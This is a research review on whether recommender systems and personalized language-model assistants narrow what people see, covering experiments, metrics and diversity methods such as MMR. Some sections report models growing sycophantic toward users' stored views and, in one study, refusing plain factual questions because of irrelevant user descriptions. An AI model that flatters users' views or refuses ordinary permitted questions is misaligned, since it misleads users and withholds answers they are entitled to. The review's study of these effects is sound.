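When researchers report that recommendations weaken filter bubbles, they may mean only that people have become more alike. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, explored this with a simulation of 1,000 users who each choose one item per round for 100 rounds. Every item has a quality and a genre, and users prefer good items close to their own taste. Anwar and colleagues define the strength of the filter bubble as a ratio:

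filter bubble effect = differences between users' average choices ÷ variety within each user's choices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the differences between users are 8 and the variety within each user's choices is 4, which gives a ratio of 2. A recommender that steers everyone toward the same blockbusters might cut the differences to 4 and leave the variety at 4. The ratio falls to 1, so the filter bubble is half as strong, but nobody's choices have become more varied. Roughly the same thing happened in Anwar and colleagues' simulation, where recommenders that learn from past choices made users more alike than they were with no recommendations but hardly changed the variety of what each one consumed.

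In the simulation, users' choices also narrowed without any filtering. When Anwar and colleagues gave users accurate information about every item's genre, the users chose items closer to their taste and covered a smaller range than users with no recommendations. Better information can narrow what people consume by helping them find what they like.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) is more favorable to recommenders. In simulations based on data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, what each user consumed mostly became more varied as they relied more on recommendations. The effect was strong and consistent for music but mild for shopping, where some recommenders slightly reduced variety at moderate levels of use. As in Anwar and colleagues' work, the users were simulated, so the results depend on assumptions about how people choose.

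An older field experiment had almost the opposite results to Spotify's. According to Holtz and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that introducing a recommender maintained or increased each person's variety but reduced the variety of what people bought overall. The experiments' different baselines explain much of the conflict.

| Study | Baseline | Variety for one person | Variety across people |
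|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Popular items | Lower among listeners | Higher |
| Lee and Hosanagar, sales | No recommender | Same or higher | Lower |
| Anwar and colleagues, simulation | No recommender | About the same | Lower |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Older personalized recommender | More titles; genres unmeasured | Higher |

A list of popular items shows everyone the same things, including some outside their interests. When personalization replaces that list with items closer to each person's taste, each person sees a narrower range, and what different people see overlaps less. Claussen and colleagues' finding about editors fits this explanation, since an editor's front page is also the same for everyone. Without any recommender, people rely on habit and what they can find themselves. Adding recommendations then shows them things other people liked, which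 can widen each person's range but also draws everyone toward the same items. The evidence for this pattern is not firm, because it comes from four studies that use different measures, and the experiments on sales and podcasts also differ in product and algorithm. Still, the pattern gives designers a reason to consider what personalization would replace. Adding personalized suggestions to a search box may widen what users see, while replacing a shared front page with a personalized one may narrow it.

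The same confusion of levels can occur with search engines. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compares visits to news sites through Google with other visits. Visitors who came through Google were more politically mixed, with an average variance of 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.92 for other visits. These figures describe the mix of people visiting each site rather than the range of news each person sees. Two sites could both have perfectly mixed audiences even if every reader visited only one of them.

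### Changed opinions are a different outcome

Many experiments test whether recommendations make people's political views more extreme. A person's opinions can stay the same while the range of what they see shrinks, so a null result in these experiments does not rule out filter bubbles, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against them.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, with about 2,500 people each, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video the participant had just watched, and in the slanted version,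 three did. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

The slanted version changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. Compared with the balanced version, it raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share for conservatives by 12 points. Most effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were conservative shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could detect changes of this size, since moderates' views did respond to whether the researchers started them on a liberal or a conservative video.

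Liu and colleagues deliberately narrowed the range in the slanted version, so their null result on attitudes shows that about twenty minutes of narrower viewing on two familiar issues has little immediate effect on opinions, not that the range stayed the same. They say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

The results from X also depended on which opinions researchers measured. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Yet Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with. Had they measured only partisanship, they would have found no effect, even though the feed was promoting different sources and people were changing whom they followed.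 Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. Experiments that only turn an algorithm off, as several earlier ones did, can therefore miss effects that occurred when people first used it.

Opinions can also change without any narrowing. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Participants' feelings about the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers selected posts for hostility, not viewpoint, so the experiment does not show whether participants saw a wider or narrower range of views.

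Null results also warrant caution because experiments compare people within the same network. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can influence what people post. If the algorithm rewards angry posts and people therefore write more of them, users with a chronological feed will see them too, and comparing these users with those who have a ranked feed will understate the effect.

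Outside politics, opinion is often the wrong measure of whether personalization narrows what people see. For example, leaving a share fund out of an answer about savings narrows the user's options without making their views more extreme.

### What users choose and what the system adds

A person may see a narrow range of content because they choose it or because the system narrows it further. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the system showed as well as what the person clicked.

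*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compares the search results people saw with the news they visited in 2018 and 2020. The partisan differences in the results were small and inconsistent, and were partly explained by what people searched for. The differences in visits were clearer. Strong Republicans visited more right-leaning news than independents in both years, and strong Democrats more left-leaning news, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and search terms. This suggests that most of the partisan difference comes from users. But results can be narrow even when personalization is weak. According to *Novelty in News Search*, audits have repeatedly found that Google's results concentrate on a few news sources, so different users may be seeing much the same narrow selection.

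In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them heavy consumers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random video from the homepage.

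The bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The estimated gap was between 0.016 and 0.047, depending on the rule the bots followed, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the most partisan viewers. In a separate test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though some remained on the homepage after 90.

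This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing far-right viewers further right in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about the range of videos people saw, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured average partisanship, which is the same for sixty centrist videos as for an even mix of far-left and far-right ones. The viewing histories also did not reflect preference alone, since real people had watched those videos while YouTube was recommending videos to them. And a bot that picks blindly from a list behaves differently from a person, who may choose the most partisan video in it.

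Earlier research on YouTube was more divided. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble, particularly for right-leaning users. It also describes a study of 800 political channels by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which found that the algorithm favored mainstream and neutral channels. YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019, so findings from before then are mainly of historical interest.

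Liu and colleagues' experiments measured the effects of users' choices and of recommendations on the same scale. Across both versions, liberals and conservatives chose 4 to 5 percentage points more videos from their own side than random picking would have produced. The slanted recommendations added 6 to 12 points. Recommendations had the larger effect in these experiments, but the researchers set the amount of slant themselves, so the comparison does not measure how much YouTube adds.

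Other evidence shows a real system adding to the effect of users' own choices. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* covers only accounts that participants already followed. For 51 participants on the far left, Twitter's algorithm increased the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22% (margin of error 5% to 43%). It seemed to reduce the visibility of right-leaning accounts by 11%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Because the participants followed all these accounts, their choice of whom to follow cannot explain the difference. Their earlier clicks and likes may explain some of it, since the algorithm learns from them.

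An accidental experiment on a large short-video platform suggests how a system can keep narrowing a feed after wrongly predicting what a user wants. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied the platform's attempt to get people to go to bed by boosting videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

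Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed those users any, it got little information to correct the mistake. The campaign forced it to show some, and it learned from the response. The experiment shows that the recommender had left out videos people would watch, but watching more videos at 3 a.m. is weak evidence that the videos were useful or that people were glad to have seen them.

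Clicks on recommendations do not measure the system's influence either. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation only saved a little effort. About 80% of viewing hours on Netflix start from recommendations, but much of that viewing might have happened without them. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people were to watch a title when Netflix recommended it to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. About half of the difference arose because Netflix recommended titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Most of the rest arose because it chose people on whom a recommendation would have an unusually large effect.

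### Data that would settle the matter

Platforms already hold most of the necessary data. For each visit, researchers would need the items the system considered, the items it displayed and their order, and what the user did with them. Surveys cannot replace these records, because people overreport how much news they read and have trouble remembering where they found it, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* explains. Web browsing records are more reliable, but they usually leave out the items people saw and didn't open.

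Researchers would also need to know what the same user would have seen at the same moment under several baselines. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) does this for two baselines by comparing the algorithmic and chronological feeds of real Twitter users. A platform could add a popularity list, an editor's selection and a random sample with little effort, since it would only have to record these lists and not display them.

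Recorded lists show how the range of what people see differs, but not how a different feed would change their behavior over time. To measure that change, platforms would have to randomly assign new accounts to different feeds. Existing users have already chosen whom to follow with the algorithm's help, which is why turning the algorithm off changed so little on X. The experiment should last at least a year, and researchers should record people's opinions separately from the range of what they see.

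Even these data would not distinguish saved effort from lost range, because they do not show whether the missing items would have been useful. Users would have to judge that by comparing the missing items with their replacements. If they rarely found the missing items useful, personalization would mostly be removing clutter. If they found them useful about as often as the replacements, it would be narrowing their range without improving the selection.

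## Whether personalized language models give narrower answers

In controlled tests, language models usually list fewer useful options when they have data about the user. The direction of this effect is fairly clear, but its size is not. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory versions of personalized assistants. Experiments on whether models also shift their judgments toward the user have had mixed results, depending on the model and the type of conversation.

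### Counting the useful options that go missing

The most direct test is part of PRISK, a framework that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. It compares a model's answers under four conditions: with no user data, with a profile, with passages from memory, and with both the profile and the passages. To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 personas (profiles taken from Reddit posts or invented) with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as one about common kinds of side income.

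The researchers first needed a list of everything a good answer might mention. For each question, they collected the answers for all 50 personas, had a language model extract the options, and merged duplicates, which left a pool of about 20 options. In a pilot with four questions, the pool stopped growing after about 20 personas, so 50 were probably enough. A judge model then marked the options that would be useful to each persona. The researchers calculated relative coverage and useful-item recall, as in the earlier savings example, and a coverage rate, the share of the pool that an answer lists.

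Suppose the pool for a question has 20 options and 8 of them are useful to a particular user. A generic answer, written without user data, lists 12 options, including 7 of the useful ones. Two personalized answers list 7 options each.

| Answer | Options listed | Useful options listed | Coverage rate | Relative coverage | Useful-item recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12 | 7 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
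| Personalized, first | 7 | 7 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Personalized, second | 7 | 3 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Coverage falls equally in both personalized answers. The first saves the user from reading about five options they have no use for, and recall stays the same. The second is just as short, but it omits five useful options, and more than half of what it includes is still of no use to the user.

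Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, and recall fell for every one in every personalized condition. The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | No user data | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
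| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| Average of 13 models | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |

For a user with eight useful options, GPT-5.4 would list about seven without a profile and fewer than three with a profile. On average, a profile and memory together cut recall by 41.7 percentage points, or about half.

Profiles caused larger losses than memory in most models. The profile was always in the prompt, whereas the system first checked whether a question needed memory. That may be why GPT-5.4-mini lost so little with memory alone. Models recovered only a small part of the loss when asked to consider, before answering, whether the personal data was necessary.

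### Who loses which options

An average loss could hide that some groups lose more than others, so PRISK also compares how often a useful option is missing for people with and without some attribute. Suppose consulting would be useful but is missing from the answers for 12 of 20 people in poor health and 6 of 30 people in good health. Those rates are 60% and 20%, a difference of 40 percentage points.

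Wang and colleagues looked closely at two questions, one about stress at work and one about side income. In 33 of 40 cases, the personalized answer listed fewer options than the generic one. A teenage musician received only 13% as many. On side income, the options varied with age, gender and health:

- Models steered people aged 22 or younger toward online surveys, small online tasks and work as virtual assistants, and left out professional work.
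- They steered women toward selling crafts and freelance photography, and mentioned better-paid careers less often.
- They tended not to suggest consulting to people in poor physical health.

The omission of consulting is the hardest to defend, because the instructions for marking useful options gave it as an example of an option that is still reasonable for a person with a physical illness. The age pattern is more ambiguous, since a teenager may have little use for professional consulting.

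These patterns come from a single question. The researchers tested 42 options against each attribute and counted a difference as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Without a correction for the number of tests, about two options per attribute could appear significant by chance. The tests compared how often each option appeared, without measuring whether it was useful to the person. The patterns are a good reason to look for stereotyped omissions on other questions, but they do not show how common such omissions are.

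### How large the loss is

PRISK probably overstates how much users lose, partly because its definition of "useful" is broad. The judge model marked an option as useful unless it was clearly impractical, harmful or irrelevant for the persona. In one published example, all 13 options in the pool counted as useful to all five personas shown, so recall equaled the coverage rate and could not distinguish clutter from other options. An adviser who picked the best four of those 13 would score only 0.31. Six people checked a sample of the markings and agreed with 84% of them on average, but they applied the same definition.

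Answer length could also explain part of the drop. Wang and colleagues report no control for it, and a personalized answer may list fewer options because it also explains why each one suits the user. Some users would prefer fewer options with more explanation. If researchers required the personalized and unpersonalized answers to list the same number of options and recall still fell, that would mean the model was also choosing worse options.

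The paper also contains conflicting estimates. The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that separates the effect of each kind of data from differences between questions and personas, to 200 pairs of persona and question under all four conditions. By this estimate, a profile lowers recall by 0.055 and memory by 0.025. If recall was on its usual scale from 0 to 1, these are losses of 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 38 and 26 in the main table.

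Another check varied the number of memory passages. With three passages and a profile, which appears to match the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5%, compared with 30.6% in the main table. The estimates all suggest a loss, but it could be anywhere from a few points to about forty.

Every profile also had all ten attributes filled in, while a real assistant may know only a few facts about a user. The memories were synthetic and deliberately close to the question's topic without helping to answer it. This is a sensible stress test, but a user's real history would include some conversations that help answer the question and many that are unrelated to it.

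### Real conversations and working memory systems

In *MemBubble* (October 2026), Tan, Sun and colleagues ran a related test with real conversations. They started from two public collections, each with about a million exchanges between people and assistants. Language models extracted preferences that users had expressed in their own words, and other models checked the extractions. The researchers then built 1,000 histories by mixing each conversation that revealed a preference with up to 50 unrelated ones.

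Each test question was about the same category as the preference but a different situation. For example, if someone preferred Python for one kind of cloud software, the question would be which programming language to use for some other task. Python would be a reasonable answer, but so would Java or Go.

Six models answered each question ten times, and a judge model grouped the answers that were equivalent for the user. The measure of variety was Shannon entropy, as in the Spotify experiment. With pⱼ as the share of answers in group j, it is:

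H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

If five answers recommend Python, three Java and two Go, the entropy is 1.49. If nine recommend Python and one Java, it is 0.47.

The entropy of the models' answers was 34% lower on average with memory than without it. GPT-6-Sol, one of the newest models tested, had the largest average drop, from 1.46 without memory to between 0.67 and 1.02 with it, depending on the memory system. All ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of questions with memory and about 6% without it.

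Giving the models the entire history in the prompt, however, hardly changed the average. The full history contained the same preference, so personal information alone does not explain the narrowing. A memory system picks out a few notes or passages and places them next to the question, which probably makes the preference look more important than it was in the conversation. The loss also shrank as the researchers added unrelated conversations to the history. With one memory system, A-Mem, models lost 1.39 distinct answers per question when the history held only the revealing conversation, and 0.54 when it also held 100 unrelated ones. If this holds in real products, new users could get the narrowest answers, because their assistant knows only one or two things about them.

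Unlike PRISK, MemBubble measures entropy, the variety across ten answers to the same question, but a user normally asks once and reads one answer. Lower entropy could reflect either saved effort or narrowing, since someone who knows Python may be glad to hear about Python every time. Tan and colleagues concede that whether a stored preference applies is sometimes debatable. They also kept only questions that had drawn varied answers in a pre-test, so the average loss of variety over everything people ask would be smaller.

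Still, models seem to be poor at recognizing when a preference does not apply. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored a single explicitly stated preference that was irrelevant to the question 86% of the time, while models ignored it 6–38% of the time. One common error the paper describes is restricting the answer to content that matches the preference, which makes the answer less diverse.

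### Whether the model takes the user's side

Counting the options in an answer doesn't show whether its judgments are slanted, so Wang and colleagues tested for slant separately. They asked models to evaluate philosophers for users with stated philosophical tastes. For a user who favored pragmatism and disliked German idealism, GPT-5.4 wrote that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog". When the researchers reversed the users' stated preferences, 94.8% of the responses reversed direction too. The slant therefore depended on what the user preferred, not just on the presence of personal data.

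These profiles stated an opinion on the subject of the question. In March 2026, Kelley and Riedl used personas without such opinions. They built 500 personas from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education, income and personality, and measured tone and stance separately in nine models. A judge model compared a personalized answer with a generic one and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. If it picked the personalized answer 50% of the time, personalization made no difference to that quality.

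| Conversation | Personalized answer more validating | Personalized answer more hedged | Effect on stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | Accepts the user's framing more in 26.8% |
| Moral judgment | 63.8% | 68.3% | Accepts the user's framing more in 50.9% |
| Debate, user disagrees | Not measured | Not measured | More open to the user's view in 72.6% |

Personalization softened the tone of both advice and moral judgments, but its effect on stance varied. When giving advice, personalized models were much more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In moral judgments, they were no more or less likely to blame the user. In debates, they conceded more.

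The result on advice may be partly due to how the researchers prepared the questions. They removed the backstory from each one, so the generic model had almost no information about the person asking. A persona gave the model details it could use to challenge that person. Real users often explain their situation in the question, in which case a stored profile would add less.

The debate result also doesn't clearly show narrowing. The researchers had told the model to defend a position, and a reply more open to the other side may contain more viewpoints than one that only repeats the assigned argument. Abandoning the position is better evidence of a problem. Kelley and Riedl tested for this with one model, Qwen3 235B, over ten rounds of argument. Giving the model the opponent's persona did not significantly increase how often it changed sides. It changed sides more often when the opponent argued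 from invented personal experience, but such arguments are a form of persuasion, and a model with no stored user data could also encounter them.

Even a little data about a user can affect a model's tone in a debate. In a further check, adding neutral text unrelated to the user did not affect Qwen3's openness. When the model was given only demographic facts about a user who disagreed, its response was the more open of the two in 83.5% of comparisons.

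### Agreement after two weeks of real use

These experiments used artificial personas and conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversation histories from 38 students at US colleges. The students used a study chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one and sent it 90 queries on average, on subjects from coursework to personal finance.

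The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which the person asking was at fault, according to readers of a Reddit forum. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The measure therefore detects when an answer leaves out the view that most of the forum's readers held.

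| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, which fits the pattern in MemBubble. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have caused much of the difference. Some of the effect did not depend on personal information. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated synthetic conversations, Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points.

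GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either kind of user data. This shows that a model can have a user's history without becoming more agreeable in this kind of test. But one model is not enough to show that the problem is fading, especially since models newer than GPT 5.1 lost recall in PRISK.

Jain and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, including the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. The match improved only when the model could work out the student's politics from the history, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Someone who never mentions politics to an assistant may therefore get much the same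 explanation as everyone else. Because each answer described only one policy, the ratings can show whether the explanations moved toward a student's views, but not how wide a range of policies the models would mention.

### Guesses about politics and expertise

Most researchers cannot study the memory of commercial assistants directly, because companies do not offer it to outside software. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, got around this by opening three ordinary ChatGPT accounts. They gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party. They entered the opinions through either memory or custom instructions, the settings page for standing instructions. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an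 account without stored opinions.

Some answers differed in what they included. When asked for the three biggest problems in the world, ChatGPT named climate change first for the Democratic persona with custom instructions but left it out for the Republican one. The Republican list began with war, which the Democratic list omitted, and also included misinformation and disruptive technology. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested renewable energy and universal education to the Democratic persona and secure borders and church programs to the Republican one. Other answers barely differed. ChatGPT's choice of news stories had no visible link to politics, and it described the effects of climate change in much the same way for everyone.

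A model asked for three items has to leave something out, so these lists show more clearly that the selection changed than that the range narrowed. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers asked most questions only once per condition. When they repeated the request for news on another day, most of the stories changed even for the same persona. They would need several answers from each account to tell how much of the difference came from the personas' politics.

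They also compared the wording of the answers using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity to the neutral answers was 32% for the Democratic persona with custom instructions and 26% for the Republican persona. If the difference is real, the Republican persona's answers were further from the neutral ones, but not necessarily narrower. The neutral answers may themselves lean one way, as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suspect.

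Personal data can also keep a user from getting any answer. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed a one-sentence description of the asker before factual questions with one right answer. Some descriptions fitted the question and others came at random from a large collection. Claude Sonnet 3, an old model, had the largest losses. For example, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research fell from 40% to 18% with random descriptions. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy fell from 53% to 44%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 45% to 42%. The better models' accuracy hardly changed on easy trivia.

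To find out why, the researchers examined 2,000 cases in which the description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model declined to answer, citing a lack of knowledge, although it typically answered the same question without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. One model refused to tell a professional swimmer who invented the hovercraft. Another declined to identify Greece as the country whose parliament is the Vouli because the user was a safecracker.

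These failures are easier to notice than a missing savings option, since the user can see the refusal and ask again. Descriptions that suggested a low reading level caused a less visible problem. Claude Sonnet 3 answered 31% of the biomedical questions correctly for these readers, compared with 41% for advanced readers. Akpinar and colleagues found that the Sonnet models sometimes gave readers with a low reading level simpler but less accurate content. A designer who infers reading level to simplify the wording could also make the answers less accurate.

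The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may refuse less often. The tests also included an instruction to be objective, which usually reduced the effect of the descriptions, so an assistant without that instruction could do worse.

### How people respond

Experiments on models alone cannot show whether people notice missing options or look for them elsewhere. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early experiment with people, suggests that users can narrow what they see by the way they ask. In it, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search engine or a conversational one based on a language model. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents. People who used the conversational version asked more one-sided questions.

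A second experiment, with 213 people, gave the conversational system an opinion. When that opinion reinforced the user's own, the user's questions became even more one-sided. Neither experiment tests personalization directly, because the system did not adapt to stored data about the user. But the second indicates that if an assistant learns a user's opinions and begins to repeat them, the user may seek opposing views less, and the narrowing could reinforce itself.

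In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before an online discussion with other people. Those whose chatbot opposed their views changed their opinions more than those who talked to either of the other two types. Here too the researchers assigned the chatbot's stance. A designer could use stored opinions to choose which side a chatbot argues, much as Helberger's deliberative news feed would choose articles that challenge the reader.

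People do not consistently prefer personalized answers either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators chose the answer that used memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that didn't in 41.9%, and judged the rest about equal. When the model was told to use memory aggressively, annotators preferred the answer without memory in 49.3% of comparisons. The researchers selected pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so these figures do not describe everyday questions.

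In PRISK, raters found personalized answers about advice only slightly less useful. On a five-point scale, the average rating fell from 4.6 without user data to 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with a profile and memory. The missing options may have mattered little, or the raters may not have known about them, and a satisfaction survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Evidence from assistants in use

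To measure how much deployed assistants narrow their answers, researchers would need to work with a company that stores real user memories and with users who agree to take part. For a sample of each user's requests for advice, the company would generate two answers with personal data and two without, to allow for chance variation. In one version of the test, every answer would list the same number of options, and in the other the number would not be fixed. Comparing the versions would show how much of any narrowing comes from worse selection and how much from shorter lists.

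The pool of options should include suggestions from several models and from human experts, so that it does not depend on what one assistant tends to mention. Users would then mark the options they would seriously consider, without knowing which answer each came from, and their choices would replace PRISK's generous rule. Researchers would also time the users' decisions. An answer would be saving effort if it shortened the decision without lowering recall. If it lowered recall, it would be narrowing the user's range, even if it was quicker to read.

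To test answers to contested questions, people with opposing views should ask the same question from their own accounts, and readers from both sides should check whether each answer includes the main argument against the asker's opinion. Looking only at the options an answer offers is not enough for these questions. Averaging the results would be misleading because slants in opposite directions could cancel out.

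Most tests so far also stop after one answer, whereas a real user can ask what else is available. A company could randomly turn memory on or off for new accounts for several months and record how often people ask such follow-up questions and whether the missing options then appear. If people usually ask and the options appear, personalization would mainly delay those options by a message. If people rarely ask, or if the assistant applies the same stored preference to the follow-up, the first answer would largely determine what they see.

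## Ways to widen the range in recommender systems

Most methods for widening recommendations take the items an ordinary recommender has scored and replace some of the highest-scoring ones with others that add variety. The designer has to decide how much predicted relevance to give up. The system also has to keep its users, because people who stop looking at the list won't benefit from its variety.

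### Penalizing repetition

A widely used method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), comes from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed choosing items one at a time and lowering a candidate's score if it resembles something already on the list. *MUSS* (2025), a paper on selecting items from very large collections, gives the formula as:

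MMR(s) = λ × Sim(s, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(s, t)

Sim(s, q) measures how well candidate s matches the user's query or profile q. The last term is the candidate's similarity to the chosen item t it most resembles. With λ = 1 the system ranks by relevance alone, and lower values give more weight to variety.

Suppose a news app has five articles about a rent cap and room for three. Articles A, B and C all argue for the cap, so A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.9 to both. D and E have a similarity of 0.3 to each of the first three and 0.4 to each other. The app has already put A first, and it gives relevance a weight of λ = 0.7 and similarity to A a penalty weight of 0.3. B has a relevance of 0.85, so its score for second place is 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31. D has a relevance of only 0.70, but its score is higher, at 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.40.

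| Article | Relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: for the cap | 0.90 | Already first | Already first |
| B: for the cap | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C: for the cap | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| D: against the cap | 0.70 | 0.40 | Already second |
| E: results of caps in other cities | 0.65 | 0.365 | 0.335 |

Ranking by relevance gives the reader A, B and C, which all make the same case. MMR gives A, D and E. With λ = 0.9, however, the penalty is too small to change the selection, and the reader gets A, B and C again.

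The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. If it compares words, D might have a similarity of 0.8 to A despite arguing the opposite. D's score would then fall to 0.25, and the list would be A, E and B, with no article against the cap. *Ranking Across Different Content Types* (2024) uses a much cruder measure for lists that mix music and podcasts. It calculates the share of items already on the list that have the same format as the candidate. This produces a mix of formats but doesn't increase variety within each one.

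Carbonell and Goldstein tested MMR on only five undergraduates, four of whom chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task. The students tended to prefer MMR for exploring a subject and ordinary ranking for looking more closely at one part of it. Carbonell and Goldstein therefore wanted to let users control λ, and suggested that users start at about 0.3 and move to about 0.7 once they knew what they were looking for.

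*QD-Rec*, a recommender paper from October 2026, still uses MMR as a baseline, along with a determinantal point process (DPP). A DPP scores the variety of the whole list at once, whereas MMR uses only a candidate's closest match. For two items with similarity s, the DPP's measure of variety is 1 − s², which gives 0.10 for articles A and B and 0.91 for A and D. The system adds the logarithm of this number to the items' relevance, with a weight on each, so near-duplicates rarely appear on the same list.

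### Matching the mix of a user's interests

MMR applies the same penalty to everyone, but people's interests differ in breadth. In 2018 the Netflix researcher Harald Steck proposed calibrated recommendations, which match the mix of items on a list to the mix in the user's history. In Steck's example, a viewer has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system that ranks by predicted interest may show only romance, because each romance film is more likely to appeal to this viewer than any action film. A calibrated list of ten would have seven romance films and three action films.

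The all-romance list looks more accurate only because the system adds up the value of every film on it. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) instead models a viewer who will watch just one. The viewer wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and a film in the genre the viewer doesn't want is worth nothing. The values of films in the wanted genre average 1 here and are distributed so that the best of n films is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average.

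| List of ten films | Total expected value | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8 | 2.37 |

A tenth romance film adds little for someone who already has nine to choose from, but a first action film is useful on evenings when the viewer wants action. The seven-to-three split gives the highest expected value for the best film, so in this case a designer does not have to give up usefulness to get variety.

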